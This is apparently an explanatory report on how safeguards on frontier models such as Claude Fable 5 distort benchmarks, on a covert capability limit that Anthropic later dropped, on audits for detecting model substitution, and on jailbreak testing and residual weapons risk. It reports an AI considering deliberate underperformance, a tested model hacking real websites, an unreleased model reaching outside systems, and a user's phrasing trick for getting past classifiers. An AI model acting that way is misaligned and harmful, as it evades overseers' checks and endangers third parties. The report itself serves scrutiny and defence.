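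Splitting the results in this way is the most informative method, but the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable's overall pass rate as 22.0% and the share of tasks refused as about 35%. A 35% share would give an overall rate of about 21.0%, while a rate of 22.0% would mean that Opus took part in only about 15% of tasks. Perhaps the 35% includes tasks that were blocked in only some attempts. The evaluators had to search for the switches because Claude Code recorded them in a separate log, not in the answer.

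The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official test on Fable because of a different usage condition, Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, so the model has no official score. The test measures abstract reasoning with puzzles that the foundation keeps private, since a model could do well on published puzzles by having seen them in training.

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, had access to Mythos instead of Fable. It tested Mythos 5 before the June release as part of Anthropic's assessment of whether the model could automate AI research. The contents list of Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that METR reported on Mythos again for the November release. Mythos suits METR's purpose because Fable's safeguards block some work on frontier language models, so METR could have mistaken a blocked ability for a missing one if it had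 tested Fable. But an ordinary customer can't learn from METR's Mythos results how long a task Fable will finish without an interruption.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that Anthropic's safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable's abilities directly. Anthropic can measure the underlying model, and so can anyone it gives access to, as METR's work demonstrates. Vals measured the product without special permission. But outsiders can't check a model-level score when the seller refuses them the model.

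### How Artificial Analysis tests the current models

Artificial Analysis still uses fallback, which sends flagged requests to another model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 on the index, the highest score of any model, and labels it "Default Fallback", after the optional API setting that lets Anthropic choose the fallback model. When Artificial Analysis used this setting for Fable 5.1 in September, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

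OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index in November. When its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, tied with Fable 5.1 at 53, Artificial Analysis labelled the Claude model "max with fallback" and the OpenAI one only "max", in a post archived by the newsletter The Code. OpenAI may also block a risky security request or send it to another model, so "max" could mean either that no safeguard interfered or that one did and its effect is included in the score. The label should make clear which is true, but the first is more likely for most of the index, because OpenAI's restrictions on Astra concern high-risk security work and the index consists mainly of office tasks, coding and science.

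Artificial Analysis has also changed how it reports blocks. In June it gave the share of tasks, about 8%, and in September the share of output tokens, about 4%. These are different measures, so the figures don't show that blocks fell by half. If Fable writes 9,000 tokens of a task and Opus writes the last 1,000, the whole task counts towards the first measure but only 10% of its tokens count towards the second. Anthropic's own figure, under 5%, is a share of sessions.

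The share of work that Opus took over also depends heavily on the benchmark. Artificial Analysis found that Opus took over on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% of GDPval-AA, a test of office work. Opus took over in more than a fifth of the Terminal-Bench trials.

### What a score should come with

Product-level scores go out of date faster than model-level ones because the seller can change the safeguards at any time. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, users complained that it had become worse. According to paddo, outside testing found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June and listed it at 55.5% by September. Anthropic had narrowed the biology classifier in between, which is a plausible cause of the increase, although the testers may also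 have changed how they ran the exam.

The benchmark can change too. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index on 9 June and 60 a week later, after Artificial Analysis had revised the index. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September and 53 on a later version of the index. Comparing that 66 with Fable 5.2's score of 65 would suggest that the newer model is slightly worse, when it is probably much better.

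Anyone who publishes a score for a restricted model should give at least the configuration, the date, the share of tasks blocked, the model that answered those tasks and the cost including fallbacks. Two of the June results for Fable 5 give almost all of this information.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1, by Anthropic | Intelligence Index, by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 84.3% | 64.9 |
| Configuration | Fable 5, high effort, fallback on | Fable 5, maximum effort, fallback on |
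| Date | June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Share blocked | 20.9% of trials | About 8% of tasks |
| Model that answered | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Cost with fallbacks | Not given | About $2,200 for Humanity's Last Exam |

The configuration has to include the effort setting, which controls how long the model works on a problem. Fable 5.1 scored from 58 to 66 on the September index depending on that setting alone, a wider range than the fallback could have caused on most benchmarks. Two testers who both write "Fable 5.1 with fallback" may therefore be describing very different purchases. The benchmark version should be given with the date, for the reasons given above.

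Rerouted requests still count toward the bill, as The Decoder noted. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task on its index at $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback, $2.03 for the newly released Opus 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. A company that pays for Fable 5 but mostly gets Opus's answers might save money by buying Opus directly.

By September, Opus 5 scored 63 on the index and cost $2.34 per task, while Fable 5 scored 62 and cost $3.14. A drug company still using Fable 5 might have lost little or no quality when a safeguard sent its biology questions to Opus 5, because a fallback gives worse answers only when the fallback model is worse at the task.

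None of this information is hard to collect. A tester who already records every answer from the API can count the refusals. Using the Claude Code logs takes more work, but Agents' Last Exam did it. Testers of models without a known fallback should also publish the figure, even when it is zero, because a missing figure could mean either that there were no blocks or that nobody counted them.

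## What happens when a restriction is hidden from the customer?

A tester can count a model's blocked requests only if the seller reveals the blocks. When Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, Anthropic hid its restriction on one subject. Customers who asked for help building a frontier language model would get an answer that Anthropic had weakened without telling them. Anthropic apologised and abandoned this hidden limit within two days.

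### The passage in the system card

In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a classifier passed their request to Opus 4.8. The hidden limit applied to work such as building the systems that train large models and designing specialised chips, and Anthropic disclosed it only in the 319-page system card. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic has since replaced that passage.

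Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the customer never sees. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the company adds to the model's activations as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the company can attach to the model without changing the original ones. None of these methods replaces Fable with another model, so a customer who checked the model's name would have found nothing wrong.

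Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy effect on the few customers concerned. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more traffic than the average customer, which would lower the share.

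Anthropic disclosed the limit in its card, and a reader of the forum Hacker News quoted the passage less than an hour after somebody posted the card there. But the disclosure was of little use to an engineer at work, who could learn from it that Fable was sometimes limited but not whether the limit applied at that moment.

### The reaction and the reversal

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a backlash that included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the limit "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. None of the critics Goldman quoted reported noticing a weakened answer from Fable, which would have been very hard because Anthropic had hidden the limit.

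Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected more to the concealment than to the filters. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible cyber and biology classifiers, however frustrating, and asked why it had not built visible ones for AI research. He said he could not trust Fable for his own work on models. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic's speed but said it had not fully restored trust.

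Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had a different complaint, which making the limit visible does not address. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down self-improving AI, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It revised the system card on 11 June and began responding to flagged requests with a visible fallback or refusal, as it already did in security and biology. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

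### Why a hidden limit can be narrower

Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the limit. An attacker who sees a block knows that a classifier caught the request, and can reword it until the block no longer appears. A visible classifier therefore needs a wider safety margin. When the limit is hidden, the attacker doesn't know which wording worked, so the limit can cover a narrower range of requests. Anthropic said that hiding the limit let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives, and warned that a visible version would produce more.

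In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Mowshowitz collected examples of users working around the visible classifiers. One user claimed that Fable would help with research into how models work if he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz presumed that such posts were mostly jokes, but a determined rival could search for a phrase that works. He also reported that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom contract terms and account bans are almost useless.

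Even so, he concluded that Anthropic should never have hidden the limit, because the number of weakened answers was the wrong thing to minimise. Customers who know a hidden limit exists will suspect it whenever an answer looks odd. He suggested that a hidden limit affecting 0.03% of requests might make people worry about 3% of them, and that a visible fallback affecting 0.3% of requests would do less damage.

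By his illustrative figures, the hidden limit weakens 300 answers in a million requests and casts doubt on 30,000, while the visible one sends 3,000 requests to Opus and casts doubt on none. Suppose the customer loses as much from a weakened answer as from a fallback. This assumption favors the hidden limit, because a customer may act on a weakened answer without knowing it. The visible limit is then better if the customer loses more than 9% as much from doubting an answer as from a fallback (2,700 ÷ 30,000). An engineer who has to repeat the work with a second model to settle the doubt loses far more than that.

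Concealing a limit completely would prevent worry only until somebody found it. Customers who learned of it would then have reason to doubt every answer they had already used.

### What the customer can no longer do

Suppose a small company training its own language model asks Fable why its training run is slow. Fable suggests a change that makes almost no difference. The problem may be hard, the company's code may contain another mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. If the product shows when it falls back to Opus, the engineers know at once that Opus wrote the suggestion and can try a different supplier, but if the limit is hidden, they may spend a week looking for a fault in their own system.

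Customers who don't know about the limit also can't evaluate Fable properly. If they test it on twenty of their own training problems before they buy, the limit lowers the score, but no task shows up as blocked. They may reasonably conclude that the model is bad at this work, when the seller has weakened it on these tasks for them. They would probably pay Fable's full price for the weakened answers too, since Fable wrote them.

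Hidden interventions may also affect more than their target. Anthropic expected almost no effect outside frontier model development, but it disclosed in its revised card that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Because of those failures, it monitored the model for apparent distress, and it reported that the launched version caused no increase. That is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the limit left nearby work, such as training a small medical model, unaffected. Some critics were sure that the limit affected far more than 0.03% of requests, and customers had no practical way to check.

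In the same card, Anthropic considered the risk that its model might, on its own initiative, undermine research at other AI developers. A hidden limit makes this harder to detect, because a developer that received unusually poor help from Fable couldn't tell whether the cause was sabotage by the model or Anthropic's own policy.

Mowshowitz rightly pointed out in Anthropic's defence that every AI company trains its models in ways that inhibit some answers without telling users, and that often the company doesn't know exactly what it has inhibited. A company can't disclose an effect it doesn't know about. But in June, Anthropic had software that identified the requests whose answers it wanted to weaken, so it could have told the customer each time.

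A model can also underperform without its developer intending it to. Before the launch, Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos 5 with its harmlessness safeguards removed. The model still considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of sensitive biology tasks.

### Earlier switching at OpenAI

OpenAI had already angered customers by changing models without clear notice. When it introduced GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT began choosing a model for each prompt. Some users suspected that OpenAI was sending expensive requests to cheaper models. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle auto fast and thinking modes*, OpenAI then restored some manual control, and users could see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button.

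The next dispute concerned safety. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to other models. According to lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user published technical data on 27 September showing that ChatGPT was passing messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a router. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said that the router worked message by message and covered "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics go well beyond acute distress.

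OpenAI had therefore announced a narrower version of the router than the one it was testing, and users had to ask to find out when it had switched models. They also couldn't turn it off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the screen still showed GPT-4o while GPT-5 was answering. Another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025), quotes OpenAI's later explanation that a "Used GPT-5" note would sometimes appear under a rerouted reply.

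In February 2026, programmers using GPT-5.3-Codex could also be switched to a weaker model without notice. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that classifiers would send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a notice when this happened, though OpenAI promised to add notices elsewhere within days. OpenAI was also still applying some of these checks to whole accounts, so a suspicious request could affect a customer's other work. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

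In *Ask HN* (2026), one subscriber reported that Codex had become slower during the afternoon and that its answers felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model. He later reported that the model switching had returned even though he had verified his identity with OpenAI.

| Case | What changed | Where the seller disclosed it | What the user saw at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
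| ChatGPT, September 2025 | Another model answered | A post about "acute distress" | At first nothing, unless the user asked |
| Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2 answered | Developer documentation | At first a notice only in a test version |
| Fable 5, at launch | Fable gave a weaker answer | The system card | Nothing |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answered | The revised system card | A notice, or a refusal with a reason |

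OpenAI informed its users poorly, but those who knew where to look could find the name of the model that had answered. Anthropic's hidden limit was worse in this respect because the model name would have stayed the same, so a Fable customer could not have detected the limit by reading the logs, as the Codex subscriber did.

### How outsiders test for a substitute

Without a useful log, a customer has to judge from the answers whether a restriction was applied. Researchers have studied this kind of detection mainly to catch sellers that advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the main detection methods and tried to defeat each of them.

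The simplest way to check which model is answering is to ask it. The open models that Cai and colleagues tested usually gave only a family name and a developer, and they reliably answered questions about their size or version less than 5% of the time. The test often failed when the model had a hidden instruction to claim another identity. ChatGPT's answer about the active model may be more reliable, since OpenAI can supply the name, but the user then has to trust OpenAI to supply the right one.

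Another method trains a classifier to recognise a model's writing style. Earlier researchers had distinguished different models this way with about 98% accuracy. Cai and colleagues used it to try to tell full models from quantised versions, which store their weights less precisely so that they cost less to run. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Benchmarks were also of little help, since the full version of one Llama model scored 78.2% on the MMLU exam questions and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A dishonest seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

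Statistical tests compare many answers from the suspect service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. One such test worked reasonably well when a large model's seller replaced every answer with one from a quantised version. When the seller replaced only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest seller.

Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word is a more sensitive test, but the tester needs a copy of the model and a seller that provides these probabilities. Anthropic did not provide them when Cai and colleagues surveyed sellers in March 2025.

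Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a much cheaper test of resellers. A model repeatedly asked to pick a random number will pick some numbers more often than others, and these preferences differ between models. The test uses 250 requests, spread across five simple questions of this kind, and compares the pattern of answers with the pattern from the official service. Across 16 models, it had a high detection rate for complete substitution, and in the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost less than five cents.

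The test can give a false positive when the settings change but the model stays the same, and a reseller that recognises the questions can pass by sending them to the real model. The test also needs a trusted service for comparison, which is a problem when the developer is the suspect, because the reference is normally the developer's own service.

This test would have missed the hidden limit in Fable. Anthropic weakened answers about training language models, so the pattern in answers about favourite numbers should have looked normal.

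### How many requests an audit needs

To detect a limit of this kind, an auditor has to measure how well the model does the work. Suppose that Fable normally solves 80% of a set of tasks and a hidden limit reduces this to 70%. Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of trials needed in each group is approximately

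n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With 0.8 and 0.7, n is about 290, or 580 trials in total. A fall to 60% would need only about 80 per group, but a fall to 75% would need about 1,090. Small reductions are therefore much harder to detect than large ones.

An attacker testing whether a reworded request gets past a limit needs one request if the block is visible, but may need hundreds if it is hidden. This made the hidden limit hard to work around, and equally hard for an honest customer to check.

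Random sampling would be impractical. The limit affects 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor who drew requests at random would meet an affected one about once in 3,300 and would have no way to recognise it. Collecting 290 affected requests would require a sample of nearly a million. If the limit lowered the pass rate by ten points on the requests it affected, the average over all traffic would fall by only 0.003 of a percentage point. Detecting that drop from the averages alone would take about 2.8 billion trials per group.

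The auditor should therefore test the suspected subject directly. Anthropic's card named the subjects, so an auditor in June could have written tasks about training systems and compared Fable's results on them with its results on other difficult programming tasks. Because the training tasks might simply be harder, the auditor can also give both sets to a model without the limit, such as Opus 4.8, and check whether Fable's lead over it is smaller on the training tasks.

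This comparison has four groups of results instead of two, which adds random variation. If Fable's pass rate falls from 80% to 70% on the training tasks and the other three rates are 80%, each group needs about 540 trials. At the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured in July, the audit would cost roughly $4,900. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but a university group might not. The tasks should also be varied, because repeating one task 540 times measures only that task, and unpublished, because a seller could recognise a public set and lift the limit for it.

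Even a clear test result would leave the cause uncertain. Miao and colleagues note that a test based only on answers can't distinguish a substituted model from other changes to the service. A drop in performance on training tasks might come from a deliberate limit, a new instruction written for another purpose, or a tendency the model acquired in training.

Special hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues ran a small model this way and lost less than 3% of its total output when it served 64 requests at once, but about 15% when it served one. It is harder to persuade sellers to offer such hardware and to disclose enough about the software for customers to understand what the proof means. If the software includes a steering vector for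 certain subjects, the hardware will correctly confirm that the approved software is running, but customers will still depend on the seller to tell them what that software does.

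## How do usage conditions enter the assessment of a model's dangers?

A hidden or faulty restriction can lose a customer a week's work, and the failure of a restriction on a dangerous ability can hurt people who have never used the model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public because it expected classifiers and vetting to keep the model's most dangerous abilities from nearly everyone who might misuse them. The soundness of that decision depended on how accurately Anthropic had estimated how well those conditions would hold.

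### From ability to residual risk

An assessor starts with what the unrestricted model could do for an attacker, then estimates who could get access to that ability and how often the safeguards would stop them. The danger that remains is called the residual risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report follows roughly this order for novel weapons, covering the threat and the models' abilities first, then the protections, and finally the overall risk.

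Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a serious cyberattack. Without the model 1% succeed, and with it 3% would. Selling the model without conditions therefore adds 20 successful attacks a year. If the conditions keep 95% of the attackers from getting its help, the model adds only one. In general,

added attacks = N × (s₁ − s₀) × f

where N is the number of attackers, s₀ and s₁ are their chances of success without and with the model, and f is the share who get past the conditions.

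A small change in f can greatly change the number of added attacks. If the conditions stop 90% of attackers instead of 95%, that number doubles. If they fail completely for one month and work as planned for the other eleven, the model adds about 2.6 attacks over the year, most of them in the month when the conditions fail.

To measure s₁, the developer has to turn off the safeguards, because a blocked answer would otherwise look like a lack of skill. For its expert trials in biology and chemistry, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

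Evaluators have to measure f with the safeguards on, and they should use easy tasks. Anthropic chose attack tasks that models at the level of its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that when an attacker failed with Fable, the safeguards were the likely reason. The release decision depends on this second kind of test because the public gets the model with its safeguards on.

Testing a model without safeguards is itself risky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that during one evaluation Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review. Conditions on customers don't prevent accidents in the developer's own tests.

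### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

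In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, although it could not be fully confident of this. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

The best evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless goal. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The model seems to have made up for missing expertise, though there were only six pairs and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

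Other results suggested less danger. In a paper exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also believes that AI is usually less useful in real work than in tests.

The assessment also depended on how the threshold was worded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In June, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, so the model would probably have crossed the old threshold. The new wording is more precise, but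 a threshold is a weak commitment if the company can move it as its models approach it. Mowshowitz accepts that a developer may sometimes loosen its rules, but wants much stronger reasons when a model is about to trigger them.

Anthropic's usage conditions made the threshold decision less important. Although the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, it restricted advanced biology on Fable and planned to give vetted researchers access through a separate programme. It then rated the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons that remained after its safeguards as low, but higher than for any earlier model and "with significant uncertainty". This remaining risk depends on the classifiers and the security of the weights as well as on the model's skill in biology.

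The conditions are weakest against the attackers CB-2 describes. Anthropic conceded that a determined state could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think states were making this a priority. Fable's filters are much more useful against the kind of attacker CB-1 describes, a lone extremist with a science degree.

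### What has changed since June

Anthropic reached the same two judgments about its next models. In July, it treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5 now answers most of the biology questions that Fable's classifiers block, so they go to a model that also needs safeguards against weapons work. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and left the biological safeguards unchanged for Fable 5.1.

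An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2 but criticised the evidence. The judgment rested mainly on expert opinion, perhaps from fewer than ten people, and only three had assessed the help the model gave with chemical weapons. In an RNA sequence design test, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so more resources might have raised the model's score. The reviewers were most worried that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of the biological and chemical risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other dangers.

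Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated the danger from novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single attacker. With ten attackers the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates Mowshowitz quotes from the report.

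On this scale, even a "low" risk can mean as much as a 2% chance per decade of a disaster that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance that a large state would try if it expected to succeed. He also notes that the chance of success should depend on how much help AI gives. Since a classifier can't stop a government from wanting a weapon, usage conditions mainly affect the chance of success.

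### The cyber judgment

The gap between the restricted and unrestricted versions is clearer in cybersecurity. When Anthropic asked its models to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. After testing Mythos 5 on simulated networks that nobody was defending, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) judged that the model could attack small, poorly protected company networks once it was inside them.

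Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did, because its classifiers consistently triggered on cyber tests and passed the work to Opus. On one exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. But nobody in these tests was trying to get past the classifiers, so while the conclusion holds for an attacker who asks directly, for a persistent one it depends on how hard the safeguards are to break.

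### How testers attacked the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works for most or all tasks, so it is much more dangerous than a task-specific one, which works for only one. These are the main results that Anthropic published in June for Fable's cyber safeguards.

| Test | What the testers attacked | Effort | Result |
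|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Single harmful answers within hours, later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
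| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited the bounty of over 1,000 hours as evidence for Fable's classifiers, but the public participants had attacked Opus. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, along with other limits on the test. For example, participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both.

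The private bounty did use Fable, but 2,000 submissions without a success don't rule out a success rate of up to about 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 2,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9985^2000). An attacker who learns from failures could do better.

AISI's result is the most informative because its experts attacked the final safeguards and made progress quickly. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure the safeguards' strength. Still, Anthropic released the model while AISI was working to extend its attack to longer tasks. Mowshowitz concludes from the August risk report that AISI is much better than Anthropic's other testers at finding new jailbreaks, and doubts that AISI is anywhere near the limit of what attackers could find.

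Within days of the launch, the Amazon researchers' jailbreak led to the export order that took Fable off the market. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards after Anthropic had added its new classifier. CAISI called them "extraordinarily strong", in a verdict relayed by Anthropic. This is encouraging, but hard to compare with AISI's findings because the verdict doesn't include the hours spent or the number of successful attacks.

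Anthropic has also invited researchers to report new cyber jailbreaks in Fable and is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for their severity. The scale is meant to include a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. Without a standard definition, a developer that reports finding no universal jailbreaks can choose how many tasks a method must unlock to count as one.

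### What the other conditions add

Classifiers act while the model is running. Most of the other conditions limit the damage when classifiers fail or when the seller has turned them off for an approved customer.

**Identity checks** reduce the number of people who can reach the less restricted version and make misuse easier to trace. They fail when an approved person is dishonest or loses control of an account, and they protect only the access routes where they are carried out. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with outside contractors helping to improve its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic later admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker.

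**Monitoring** can catch misuse that the classifiers miss, but only in traffic that the seller records. In the contractors' case, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging that reviewers relied on, so nobody was monitoring the unblocked traffic, which most needed it. Anthropic eventually searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate safety testing. Employees read those 62 and found no clear misuse.

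Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised the real-world risk, but says the lapse makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. Its February risk report had not covered the contractors' platforms. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

**Data retention** lets investigators search past use. Anthropic could look back over eleven months because the contractors' transcripts still existed. It normally deletes Fable and Mythos customers' data after 30 days, so if it learns of a new jailbreak in December, it may be unable to find out who used it in October. Longer retention would help, but it would also expose more of customers' confidential work to theft or misuse.

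**Removing access** stops further use but can't take back answers the model has already given. A few contractors had unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, without biological classifiers, for about two weeks before Anthropic cut them off, which it did within 90 minutes of learning about the access.

Monitoring has caught real attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO (2026) reported that this activity included attempts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos.

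This is some evidence that Fable's restrictions deter attackers or send them elsewhere. But Fable was on sale for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic selected the most notable of the cases it had detected. An attacker who got past both the classifiers and the monitoring would not appear in the report.

### Are conditions enough for a wide release?

Anthropic argues that it can sell Fable widely because a universal jailbreak should be slow and expensive enough for the company to detect and stop it before anyone uses it at scale. It does not claim that its safeguards are unbreakable. It expects the cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which gives it time to respond, but only if it notices the attack.

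The argument is fairly convincing for large-scale cybercrime, in which an attacker needs the model's help repeatedly, but less convincing for biology. Anthropic believes that long, repeated assistance adds more danger than a single exchange, which is probably true on average. Mowshowitz replies that a weapons team may be stuck on one problem that a single answer could solve. Even if the company then banned the account immediately, it could be too late.

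Critics also argue that developers pay too much attention to attacks on the classifiers. Mowshowitz suspects that anyone who evades the classifiers may well have found a way to use the model where they don't run. The contractors' case supports him, because jailbreak testing would not have revealed an internal setting that turned the classifiers off. Stealing the model's weights is another way to avoid the classifiers, and Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's security for its weights still does not aim to stop nation-states.

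As downloadable models catch up with Fable, s₀ rises towards s₁ and Fable adds less danger, with or without its conditions, but the attacks still happen. A developer could truthfully report that its own model adds less risk than before even though the total risk has risen, so a good assessment should include both the added risk and the total. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's August report with doing so.

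Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different attackers. The published tests support the claim that Fable's conditions stop most amateurs and slow experts, but they offer little reassurance about a state that can steal the weights. It is therefore misleading to call a release "safe" without specifying which attackers the claim covers and which conditions it assumes.

The claim also needs reassessing when those conditions change. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Since June, the company has narrowed Fable's biology classifier and opened Mythos to verified individuals. Neither change made the weights more capable, but both could change how many attackers reach a dangerous ability. The August risk report covers events up to 15 July, three weeks before the biology change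 and about three months before individuals could apply for Mythos.

OpenAI has moved towards assessing a model together with its safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. The need for safeguards at that stage became clear when an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

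In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This improves on a single decision at launch because different people have access to the model at each stage.

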